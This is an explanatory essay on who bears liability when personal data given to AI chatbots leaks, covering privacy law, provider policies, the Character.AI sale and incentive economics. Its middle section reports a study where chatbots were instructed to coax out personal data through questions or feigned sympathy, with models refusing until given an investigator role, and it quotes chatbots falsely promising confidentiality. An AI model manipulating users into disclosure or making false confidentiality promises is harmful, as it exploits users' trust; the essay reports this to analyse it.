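Australian Privacy Principle 4 covers unsolicited personal information. According to OAIC's *Chapter 4 APP 4 dealing with unsolicited personal information* (2019), a company that receives such information must decide within a reasonable time whether it could lawfully have asked for it. If not, the company must destroy the information or remove what identifies the person, as long as that is lawful and reasonable. If it keeps the information, it must keep it secure. A developer therefore gains little in Australia by proving that the patient volunteered the diagnosis, because the developer would then have to explain why it hadn't considered deleting the diagnosis.

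The two chapters are hard to reconcile when applied to chatbots. In the newer one, the regulator lists what people tell an AI chatbot on an organisation's website as solicited information. In the older one, it advises treating anything beyond what the organisation requested as unsolicited, such as financial records attached to an application form. The sister's condition in the patient's letter could count as either. If it is solicited, the developer generally needed her consent. If it is unsolicited and the developer couldn't have collected it without her consent, the developer should delete it. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but either way the developer would struggle to justify keeping that information for weeks.

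New Zealand Parliament's *Privacy Act 2020* (2020) defines collecting information as taking "any step to seek or obtain" it, and excludes receiving unsolicited information. A developer that received a diagnosis without seeking it wouldn't have the duties that apply to collecting, such as telling people why it wants the data. It would still have to protect the diagnosis, because the duty of security applies to whatever an organisation holds. "Any step" is broad, though, and a patient could argue that building an app to receive people's letters is a step to obtain what they contain.

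### Asking under the GDPR

Under the EU's GDPR, a company that receives and stores personal data is processing it, whether or not it asked for the data. The developer is therefore responsible for the security of a diagnosis that the patient volunteered. Asking still matters under two general principles, fairness and *data minimisation*. Data minimisation limits a company to the personal data it needs for its purpose.

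A company can weaken the second principle by stating a broad purpose, such as "improving services", that could justify almost any question. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), which gives this example, instead proposes judging what an agent needs by the task the user authorised. By that standard, an assistant may ask for a diagnosis to write an insurance letter, but not for the patient's whole medical history.

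People describe tasks loosely, so it can be hard to tell how much data a task needs. "Write to my insurer about last month's scan" calls for a few facts, whereas "help me deal with my insurer" might reasonably require a policy, a diagnosis and several old letters. A developer should get some leeway with the second request, but less if the assistant asked for everything at the start when it could have asked for each item as it was needed.

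Fairness matters because the developer may later argue that the user is responsible for the data. The European taskforce on ChatGPT thought a company should not make users responsible for personal data it could expect them to type. That reasoning is stronger when the company's own software asked for the data.

### How much more people reveal when a chatbot asks

The instructions that a company gives a chatbot can greatly change what people tell it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available models with four sets of instructions:

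- The *benign* chatbot had only ordinary instructions to converse.
- The *direct* chatbot had to ask openly for personal information in every exchange.
- The *user-benefits* chatbot had to give a useful answer first and then ask.
- The *reciprocal* chatbot also had to show sympathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences and assure users of confidentiality.

Participants chatted about whatever they liked and learned the study's full purpose only afterwards. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation and sorted them into 103 categories.

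People told the benign chatbots very little about themselves. They disclosed significantly more to the other three kinds, and over 90% of the people who used those disclosed something. Before the chat, a voluntary form offered participants a more personalised conversation in return for personal data, but only 24% disclosed anything in it. This may be partly because they had come to talk to a chatbot, not to fill in forms.

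The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most data, with no significant difference between them, but people noticed the questions. They trusted the direct chatbots less than the benign ones. They also rated both the direct and user-benefits chatbots as riskier, and were more likely to report giving them false details. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, and 33 of them had used one of these two kinds.

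The reciprocal chatbots collected less, but people trusted them about as much as the benign ones and seldom reported lying to them. Nobody who used one reported discomfort. This is a problem for the view that users should protect themselves, because those who did were mostly people who could see that the chatbot was prying. Users who confided in a sympathetic chatbot seemed to choose more freely, but they had less warning.

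Zhan and colleagues wrote the instructions to extract data, so their results show what a company could do, not what ordinary assistants do. The models refused a plain instruction to ask for personal information until the researchers gave them a role such as investigator. Each person had only one conversation, and people revealed ages, hobbies and countries far more often than health conditions. They might reveal much more to a companion app that talks to them every night. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which people disclosed more to chatbots that seemed human or appeared to share something in return. *Power of Words* (2025) examines how a chatbot might choose its wording to get a particular secret without the user noticing.

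*iPrefBench* (2026) gives a way to measure excessive questions from ordinary assistants. It tests agents that operate a phone for their user, and its labels separate the details an agent can infer from those it can learn only by asking. *Recall* is the share of the necessary details that the agent asked for, and *precision* is the share of its requests that covered a new necessary detail. Suppose an insurance letter needs a policy number, a diagnosis and a treatment date. An assistant that asks for all three, and also the patient's marital status and full medical history, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 60%. A regulator could use the same measures, but somebody would first have to decide what the letter needs.

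### Questions, forms, uploads and friendliness

Few disputes will involve a chatbot instructed to pry. More often, the assistant will have invited the information in some weaker way, and the views on blame differ over how much an invitation should count.

Suppose a patient asks for an insurance letter and the assistant asks which condition it concerns. The question is necessary, and *iPrefBench* would mark an agent down for leaving out one like it. The only argument for blaming the patient is that the answer could have been shorter. The developer did nothing wrong under data protection law by asking, so a claim against it has to rest on what happened to the answer. A jury dividing the fault would have little reason to assign any to the patient for answering or to the developer for the question.

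In case B the question helps the clerk but makes little difference to the patient, who can claim from the clinic either way.

A form field is a plainer request, and a person at the developer or the clinic decided to include it. Much depends on whether the field is compulsory, because a patient who can't submit the form without entering a diagnosis has little choice, while one who fills in an optional field has more. The Australian regulator gives the example of a bank that asked for marital status on its standard application form, although the answer didn't affect who could open an account. Those who treat the assistant as a defective product could argue that leaving out such a field is safer and costs nothing. Those who blame the deployer would hold the clinic responsible for a field it added, even if the developer supplied everything else.

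An assistant with an upload button asks for data without specifying which data it needs. A patient who wants help with a letter that needs one test result might attach a 60-page hospital record. The case for blaming the user is strongest here, because the patient chose the file and could have checked it. But removing the other 59 pages is tedious, and the developer made uploading the whole file the easy option. The developer could also have deleted the file once the letter was finished. A jury could reasonably assign the patient some of the fault for attaching the whole record and the developer more for keeping it.

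A friendly manner is the hardest case to judge, because the assistant may never ask for anything. Warmth alone is not a request, and a colder chatbot would be a poor companion for someone in distress. But the Australian regulator considers whether an organisation manipulated people's choices or took advantage of their vulnerability when deciding whether the organisation collected data fairly. Shi and colleagues classify replies that draw out sensitive information as manipulative, even if no designer intended that effect.

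A company chose the chatbot's character and can measure whether it makes people disclose more. Someone who blames the assistant might point out that no person wrote the sympathetic reply, but if the company kept a warmer version because it collected more health information, the warmth was a way of asking for it. A chatbot that promises confidentiality while contractors read the chats is a simpler case, because the promise is false.

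### What would settle a dispute

The conversation would show whether the assistant asked about the diagnosis before the patient mentioned it, which both sides may misremember. The patient often has a copy in the app's chat history. The conversation doesn't show why the assistant asked. The best evidence for that is usually the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, changing the system prompt was enough to make a model that rarely asked for personal data ask for it regularly.

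If the clinic's prompt told the assistant to gather a full medical history before writing anything, the request came from whoever wrote the prompt, which might be the clinic, the developer or a contractor. On services such as OpenAI's GPT Store, outsiders write the prompts for millions of custom chatbots, so the patient may have been using a stranger's chatbot on a well-known company's website.

A prompt that doesn't tell the assistant to ask for data doesn't clear the developer of blame, because models don't follow their instructions exactly. In the experiment, over half of the direct chatbots answered the user's question before asking for data, although nobody had told them to answer first. One of the smaller models tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges, despite instructions to continue. An expert could instead replay the patient's conversation 100 times with the same model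 and prompt. If the assistant asks for the full history in 60 replays, the developer could have found the problem in testing, but if it asks in only one, the question looks more like an accident. This test works only if the developer has kept the old model version and a dated copy of the prompt.

If the claim is that the assistant's friendly manner led the user to share the data, the most useful records would be the company's own comparisons between versions, which would show whether it knew that one version got users to share more. Other users' logs could also reveal a pattern, but they contain those users' private information, so a court might have an expert count the assistant's requests for data without disclosing the chats to either side.

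Without its old prompts, the developer will struggle to show under the GDPR that its questions were necessary. In an American negligence suit, missing records instead disadvantage the patient, whose saved copy of the chat may be the only evidence available without a court order.

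## Whether the user knew and chose what would happen

Whether or not the assistant asked for the data, the company can argue that the user typed it in knowing what would happen to it. Like consent through terms of use, this argument doesn't excuse a plain fault, such as a memory feature that leaks data. It is stronger when the company acted on purpose, as when it trains on chats, pays people to read them, keeps them for years or sells them with the business.

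Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's highest court held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. Companies can sometimes rely on their legitimate interests instead of consent, but they must then tell people what they are doing and let them object. California's privacy law allows companies to collect personal data but gives residents rights over it, including the right to delete it and to opt out of its sale.

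### What the policies and settings allow

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They followed the links from each company's main policy, then opened new accounts and collected any other documents the chatbots linked to. OpenAI relied on at least six policies.

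All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Most users who objected had to opt out, and some companies offered no way to do so. The training material could include health details and uploaded files, and at four companies it seemed to include children's chats. King and colleagues studied what the companies disclose, so their findings don't show what the companies do with a particular chat.

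*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, settings screens and help pages of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers trained on consumer chats by default. Some controls also worked in ways users would be unlikely to guess. One provider made users choose between keeping their chat history and limiting the use of their chats. Another kept chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user agreed to training, although users could still delete them.

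At two or more of the providers, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrode the user's opt-out for the whole conversation. A patient who had turned training off and then clicked thumbs-up because the insurance letter was good would have put the diagnosis into the training data without knowing it.

All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Google put a warning about this in the chat window, telling Gemini users not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Reviewed chats could stay on a provider's systems for up to three years after the user deleted them, and scores from safety checks for up to seven.

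Companies have found more uses for chats since May 2025. Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements in December 2025. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Personalised advertising in ChatGPT is on by default and draws on past chats if the memory feature is on. Christakis accepts that the five providers keep their promises not to sell chats, but thinks users can't find out which suppliers see them.

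Regulators and claimants have objected to some of this. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* (October 2026) reports that claimants in a proposed class action accuse OpenAI of training on children's chats without valid consent. The promises Ireland's regulator won about private messages don't cover what people type into a chatbot.

Many users know little about the privacy risks of chatbots. In one study that Christakis cites, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of them.

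### Chats that users made searchable

Users whose ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google in the summer of 2025 had made the clearest choice. To make a chat searchable, a user had to press the share button, create a link and tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller text underneath explained that the chat could then appear in web searches.

At the end of July the magazine Fast Company reported that Google had indexed about 4,500 shared chats, some about mental health and family problems. OpenAI withdrew the option within about a day. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. The company also began working with search engines to remove the pages.

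Users could have left the box unticked, and they could delete a link afterwards. But deleting a link did not remove saved copies of the chat, and 404 Media reported the following week that a researcher had saved nearly 100,000 of the chats.

A user who sued OpenAI over this would probably struggle, because the text beside the box described what happened. But the label was easy to misread. Someone sending a chat to a friend might have thought "discoverable" meant the friend could find it. OpenAI's decision to drop the option suggests it didn't think ticking the box was good evidence of what people wanted.

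According to King and colleagues, Amazon also posted shared chats from its Nova chatbot for search engines to index, after removing the user's name.

### Contractors reading chats

The people whose conversations OpenAI's contractors read made a less active and less informed choice. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for consumers, and its name doesn't mention human readers. Constantin reports that when 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, and that it pointed to a help page after publication.

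Cox reports that one person who works with the prompts thought users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Cox also describes prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, which suggests they did not expect a stranger to read it. Contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's stored memories, which can include where the user lives and what they have asked about before. A patient who carefully left their name out of an insurance letter might still be recognisable to a reviewer.

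A user who found the setting could have turned it off. That should keep later chats from these reviewers, but not from the staff who check for people planning violence. A user who didn't know about the reviewers had little reason to look for the setting. The two users' suit over these reviews, which Law360 reported in September 2026, depends on this point and is still at an early stage.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for having contractors review some chats. Their ratings help train ChatGPT to flatter people less, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame an especially flattering version for users' suicides. But OpenAI could tell people plainly about the reviews before doing them.

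Arguing that the contractors can't identify anyone would not help OpenAI in Europe. In *EDPS v SRB*, its 2025 ruling on the duty to inform users, the Court of Justice judged whether data was personal from the collector's position, not the recipient's. OpenAI knows which account each chat came from, even if the contractors don't.

Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews chats only from users who have turned on the relevant setting. Christakis found in February that Claude, like the other four chatbots, trained on chats by default, so some users with the setting on may never have changed it.

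### Character.AI's chat logs

Character.AI's users had even less reason to expect what happened to their chats. Under American bankruptcy law, if a company files for bankruptcy while its privacy policy prohibits passing personal information to outsiders, it can sell that information only in line with the policy, or with the court's approval after an independent *consumer privacy ombudsman* has been appointed to advise on the sale.

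Character.AI updated its privacy policy on 1 July 2026, while it was already looking for a buyer, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. The policy allowed the transfer of personal information if the company was sold. It also included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", quoted in *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to show what earlier versions contained and how it had told users about the changes.

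Users who asked the chatbot got a simpler answer. The Justice Department's filing quotes it describing itself as "a safe, confidential space" and promising to share nothing without permission. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". Even if nobody at the company wrote those sentences, a user who had just read a promise of confidentiality had no obvious reason to check it against the privacy policy, much like the customer in the Air Canada case.

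The company announced its bankruptcy in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). In its answer about what would happen to chats, it said that its privacy practices were unchanged and that users could delete their accounts or export their data, but it did not mention that a buyer might receive the chats. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), posted on 5 November, gave people until 18 November to object to the sale. Objections had to be in writing, reach the court clerk in Wilmington, Delaware, and go to several sets of lawyers. Few users of an entertainment app could manage that in 13 days, so the only practical step was to delete the account and lose its characters and conversations.

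The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November and signed a contract three days later. Rijo (2026) describes the terms in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract required a court order that let the data move "without requiring any further consent" from anyone and protected the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations. In the contract, Character.AI made promises about users' consent and the treatment of minors, but those promises expire when the sale closes.

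On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it is not selling to a data buyer, since the new owner will run the platform and users need their chat histories to continue. It also says that no accounts of under-18 users will transfer. This improves on the earlier plan, but it depends on knowing users' ages, and a 14-year-old who registered as an adult may be treated as one.

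The attorneys general who oppose the sale objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy and could sell the data again. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks the old policy would bind the buyer unless users agreed to a change, but she would still require the company to ask each customer to opt in to the transfer. *AI Weekly*, published by the privacy organisation EPIC, quotes an EPIC lawyer who describes bankruptcy as a way to escape privacy obligations without penalty.

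North Carolina's attorney general says the court has ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The outcome depends on the judge, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

Some ChatGPT users took the sensible precaution of deleting their chats. OpenAI had told them that it would erase deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. But on 13 May 2025, in copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and others, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The newspapers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would erase the evidence.

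The order covered consumer accounts and some business ones, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their chats at all. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. Wang also refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to protect his own chats.

OpenAI published an explanation on 5 June, more than three weeks after the order. A consumer who read it could do nothing about chats already deleted, and could avoid the order in future only by typing less or using a different service. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

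OpenAI kept deleted chats because a court ordered it to, so neither the company nor the users who relied on the delete button are to blame. If a preserved chat had leaked, blame would have depended on how well OpenAI had secured it. The company said it stored the chats separately and let only a small legal and security team see them. Its earlier design still affected which chats were kept, because it had never stored some business customers' chats, so the order had none to preserve.

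### The same excuse outside AI

Companies have also blamed users' choices in cases not involving chatbots. In 2018 and 2019, unknown people entered huge quantities of phone numbers into a Facebook tool for finding friends, which matched each number to the account that used it. In April 2021, the data of about 533 million users appeared online. Unless a user had changed the setting, anyone could find their account by phone number, even if the number was hidden from public view.

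One of the German users sued, and Facebook replied that he could have changed the setting and that its pages explained how. On 18 November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that making "everyone" the default probably broke the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. It made no final finding against Facebook and sent the case back to the appeal court in Cologne, which also had to examine whether the user had validly consented. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had gone further in 2022, when it fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €265 million over the same leak.

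Both decisions draw on the idea that people's data should be protected before they touch any settings. Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies, by default, to use only the data necessary for each purpose and not to open personal data to an indefinite number of people unless the person it belongs to acts to allow it. OpenAI's unticked box for searchable chats seems to meet the second requirement. Training on everyone's chats by default is harder to defend under the first, because a developer would have to explain why improving its model requires chats from people who never considered whether to allow this use.

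The genetic testing company 23andMe had a better excuse than Facebook. Between April and September 2023, a hacker logged in to about 14,000 customers' accounts with passwords leaked from other websites. Many of those customers used a feature that shows their genetic relatives, so the hacker could also collect information about nearly seven million other people. The company's lawyers wrote to victims that users had "negligently recycled" their passwords.

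23andMe's customers could have chosen new passwords and turned on two-step verification, which asks for a code as well. But reused passwords are common and this kind of attack is well known. In a joint investigation published in June 2025, the UK and Canadian privacy regulators found that 23andMe had not required two-step verification or an extra check before anyone downloaded raw genetic data. It had also missed signs of the attack over the summer and began a full investigation only in October, after an employee saw the stolen data for sale. The UK regulator fined the company £2.31 million, while Canada's privacy commissioner has no power to fine.

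The regulators were deciding only whether 23andMe had met its own duties, and a jury might well reduce the compensation of a customer who reused a password. But password reuse is no reason to reduce the compensation of most of the victims. They had agreed to be visible to their relatives, and a hacker reached them through a relative's account, whatever their own passwords were. The patient's sister is in a similar position if the patient's chat account has a weak password.

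### What makes a choice count

A user's choice is a good reason to shift blame to the user when the company gave a clear warning as the user entered the data, made the protective option the default and provided a working way to undo the choice. OpenAI's searchable links came closest to meeting these conditions, but the warning was in small text and users could not undo the choice for chats that others had already copied.

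Gemini's notice about reviewers appears where people type, so it informs them better than a policy they accepted months earlier. But the patient needs a letter that names a diagnosis, and a warning not to enter confidential information doesn't offer another way to get one. Christakis argues that warnings are not enough if the product keeps encouraging people to do what the warnings forbid. People also stop noticing a sentence they see every day, so a notice that appeared only when a message seemed to contain a name and a diagnosis would be harder to ignore. OpenAI already runs a filter to find personal information before contractors read a chat, so it could presumably run one before the user presses send.

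Defaults matter because they apply to everyone who never opens the settings. Developers would answer that if training and review were off by default, few people would turn them on and models would improve more slowly. That may well be true, but if few users would agree when asked, it is hard to treat the current default as their choice. Developers could also pay people to supply conversations, or ask permission to use a single chat after it ends, when the user knows what is in it.

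Letting users undo a choice helps only if they can do it before the harm is done. Deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and Character.AI's users can't be sure that a new owner will honour deletion after the sale closes. A developer could wait 30 days before using a chat for training or review, so that users who change their minds can delete it in time. Christakis also recommends that a feedback click never override an opt-out, and that users be able to keep their chat history without agreeing to training.

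For the most sensitive conversations, Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" with no training or advertising, short retention and very little human access, partly enforced by encryption. The patient could then confide in the assistant without relying on the company's promises. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, offers some of these protections by keeping health conversations separate and not training on them. A sealed mode would make it harder for the company to notice someone in danger, and unless the app suggested it, it would protect only people who remembered to switch it on. Christakis accepts that the idea needs testing.

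These differences could change the award in case A, though not in case B, where the patient never used the assistant. Suppose the stranger was a contractor who recognised the patient from the letter and told others. If the app had warned about reviewers beside the text box, and the patient had typed their name anyway, a jury might put 40% of the fault on the patient, who would recover $6,000. If the patient had turned training off and a thumbs-up had overridden that choice without telling them, the jury would have little reason to reduce the award.

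## How the choice of rule changes what each party does

The rule a jury uses to decide who pays for a leak also affects later leaks, because a company or user that expects to pay has a reason to take care. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should keep the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them as low as possible. One way to do that is to make the *least-cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, pay for the loss. The economist Steven Shavell later worked out mathematically how careful each party will be under different rules.

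### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a user of a consumer assistant has a 2% chance each year of a leak that costs them $10,000, so their expected loss is $200 a year. The developer can cut the chance to 0.5% by keeping each user's entries separate, which costs $20 per user. The user can cut it to 1% by removing names and other details from everything they type, which takes time worth $60. If both take care, the chance falls to 0.25%.

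| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 2% | $200 | $200 |
| User only | $60 | 1% | $100 | $160 |
| Developer only | $20 | 0.5% | $50 | $70 |
| Both | $80 | 0.25% | $25 | $105 |

The cheapest outcome is for only the developer to take care. If the user also took care, they would spend $60 to prevent another $25 of expected loss.

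If the user bears the whole loss, the developer gains nothing by spending $20, unless customers notice and reward it. The user spends $60 to avoid $100 in losses, and the total cost is $160. If the developer bears the loss, it spends $20 to avoid $150, the user does nothing, and the total is $70. If each bears half, the developer still spends $20, because doing so saves it $75. The user would save at most $50 by spending $60, so they don't spend it, and the total is again $70.

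A negligence rule can reach the same result. The developer spends the $20 to avoid being found careless, and the user bears the remaining $50. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) shows how a court could set the award if the developer didn't spend the $20. The developer would pay (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ × X, where p₀ is the actual chance of a leak, p₁ is the chance with proper care and X is the loss. Here that is three-quarters of $10,000, or $7,500, because proper care would have prevented three leaks in four.

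But a court would have to know both chances, while under strict liability it only needs to know the loss. Buiten and colleagues therefore prefer strict liability where failures are rare but hit many people at once, and give a theft of personal data as an example. They developed the paper from a report for a Brussels research centre that had support or input from Google, Vodafone, a European consumer organisation and the European Commission.

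### When the user can prevent the leak more cheaply

Now suppose that the whole risk comes from one file, the plans for an unannounced merger. The user recognises it at a glance and can leave it out at a cost of $5, which cuts the chance of a leak to 0.1%. The expected loss falls to $10 and the total cost to $15. The developer can't tell that the merger is secret, and even with its $20 precaution the total cost would be $70.

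The opposite rule is now best. If the developer bears the whole loss, the user has no reason to leave the file out, and the total is $70. If the user bears it, the total is $15. So people who would blame the user are right about files like this one, but not about a diagnosis the letter needs.

Splitting the loss in half works in both examples because each precaution costs less than half of what it saves. It fails when precautions cost more than that. Suppose the developer's only option is to rebuild its memory store for $120 per user, which would remove the risk and prevent $200 of expected loss. The rebuild is worth doing, but a developer that bears half the loss would save only $100, so it leaves the store as it is. The user would have to spend $60 to save $50, so they do nothing either.

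Splitting liability weakens each party's incentive to take care, an effect economists call dilution. In the model used by Buiten and colleagues, two parties who each bear half the loss stop spending on care once another dollar would prevent less than two dollars of harm. Joint and several liability doesn't solve this, because a company that pays the whole loss then recovers the other company's share.

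Dilution is worse when a precaution works only if both companies take it. In case B, separate accounts at the clinic may be useless unless the developer's software keeps them apart, and that software feature may be useless unless the clinic sets up separate accounts. If either company doubts that the other will do its part, it won't pay for its own. Buiten and colleagues suggest that a company that can't prove it took care should bear the whole loss, which would give both a reason to keep records.

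Contracts can also correct a rule that puts liability on the wrong party. If the law made the clinic pay for a fault that the developer could fix for $20, the clinic could pay the developer to fix it. A hospital chain might be able to negotiate that, but a patient using a free app can't. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, think present rules often hold the wrong person liable. The human who approves an AI system's last step may be liable, while whoever designed the faulty memory is not.

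### Card fraud in Britain and the United States

The model assumes that companies respond to the losses they bear. Research on computer security suggests that they do. *Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) reviews this research and concludes that systems often fail because the organisations defending them don't bear the full cost of failure.

The best-known example is the cash machine. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, a 1993 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes how banks responded when customers denied making a withdrawal. In the United States, banks had to refund the money unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks replied that their systems could not be wrong, so the customer must be lying or mistaken, or a friend or relative must have used the card.

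Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* reports that banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong, grew careless and then suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud.

The lower American spending is surprising, since banks that bear the losses should spend more. According to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, British banks spent more because they installed special hardware to protect PINs, which they used mainly as something to point to when customers complained. Most American banks, which had to refund the money anyway, protected PINs in ordinary software. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls the economist Hal Varian explaining to him that the British banks became lazy because the law shielded them.

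An AI company that can avoid liability by proving consent has a reason to spend money on notices and logs that win disputes instead of on separating its users' data. Anderson (2012) describes a similar effect in online shopping, where a password check for card payments spread despite its poor design because shops that used it got more favorable liability rules. In many countries, cardholders then had to cover disputed payments on the grounds that someone had used their password.

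British banks also learned less about their own faults. In 1992 the responsible minister said that errors affected no more than two in three million transactions. During a lawsuit brought by hundreds of customers, the banks' figure rose to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed that the real rate was about one in 10,000. One bank had a policeman prosecuted for attempted fraud after he complained about six withdrawals totalling £460, though it had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. A court convicted him, but he won his appeal.

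In the United States, false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year, too little to justify a serious security programme. British bankers nevertheless feared that automatic refunds would lead to a great many false claims.

The comparison between countries is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Anderson interviewed former bank staff and criminals, and read victims' statements, while working as an expert for customers who were suing the banks. This was a good way to learn how fraud happened, but it didn't control for differences between the countries other than their refund rules.

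### Britain's refunds for payment scams

Britain has run a more recent test. In an *authorised push payment* scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. For years, many banks refused refunds because the victim had authorised the payment, as a user authorises an assistant to act. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most such victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. The sender's bank can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who took too little care, but neither exception applies if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

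Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, compared scams in the rule's first year with those in 2023. It used data from firms that handle 95% of these payments and counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Monthly losses were about 21% lower, a drop of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%, including scams the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

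The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and instead checked whether the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms that had received the highest rates of scam money cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%, and some did not cut them at all. Frontier Economics accepts that some of the worst firms were probably catching up anyway. But in interviews, firms that had rarely paid refunds before described the rule as a main reason for new spending. One said its losses were about half what it had forecast.

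Recipients' banks had usually paid nothing before the change, which made them bear half the loss. That was evidently enough to make them act. Nobody knows which precautions they would have taken if they had borne the whole loss, so the evaluation can't show whether splitting the loss stopped them from doing more.

Preventing scams, handling claims and reporting cost the firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which is less than the fall in losses. Scams not yet reported might add £18 million a year to the benefit. But losses from international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million, and some criminals had probably switched to them. If the rule caused all of that increase and the £18 million is included, its net effect is between a cost of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule has a net benefit, because scams would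 probably have grown without it.

More recent figures look worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised scams rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. The banks' trade association, which produced this count, includes international payments and larger companies, which the refund rule doesn't cover. It also counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, sometimes long after the payment. The increase doesn't contradict the evaluation, but it suggests that the refund rule can't control scams by itself.

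The banks point out that 58% of these cases begin on online platforms, and they want technology companies to contribute. The platforms could block fraudulent advertisements before anyone pays, but they bear none of the loss under the refund rule. A model developer is in the same position if only the clinic has to compensate patients. *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, schedules a formal consultation on the rule for December 2026.

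### Breach-notification laws

A lighter rule makes companies tell people about a leak without making them pay for it. California's disclosure law took effect in 2003, and the other American states followed at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), they used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6.1% on average.

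The laws could have this modest effect because companies protect data better to avoid the embarrassment of a notice, or because people who receive one cancel their cards before a thief uses them. The study measured complaints, so the measured effect could be too small if notices made people more likely to discover and report a theft.

Notification would probably help less with a leaked diagnosis than with a leaked card number, because a bank can replace the number but nobody can make a client forget that the patient has epilepsy. A notice would still tell the patient whom to sue, and without one the patient might never find out how the client knew.

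### How AI companies and their customers have responded

Nobody has run a comparable test on AI assistants, but companies' behaviour offers some clues. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers not to train on their data without permission, whereas the providers of all five consumer chatbots that Christakis examined trained on chats by default. A hospital has to answer to patients and regulators, so it asks for such promises and can choose another provider, while consumers bear the loss from a leak but can't negotiate.

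Liability isn't the only possible reason for the difference, since businesses also pay more and have trade secrets to protect. The clearest case is American health care, where the largest developers offer clinics the special contract the law requires.

Organisations that would bear a loss themselves have also restricted their staff's use of AI tools. Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. This fits the merger example, because Samsung knew which code was secret and OpenAI did not. A ban costs more than $5, though, if staff lose a useful tool.

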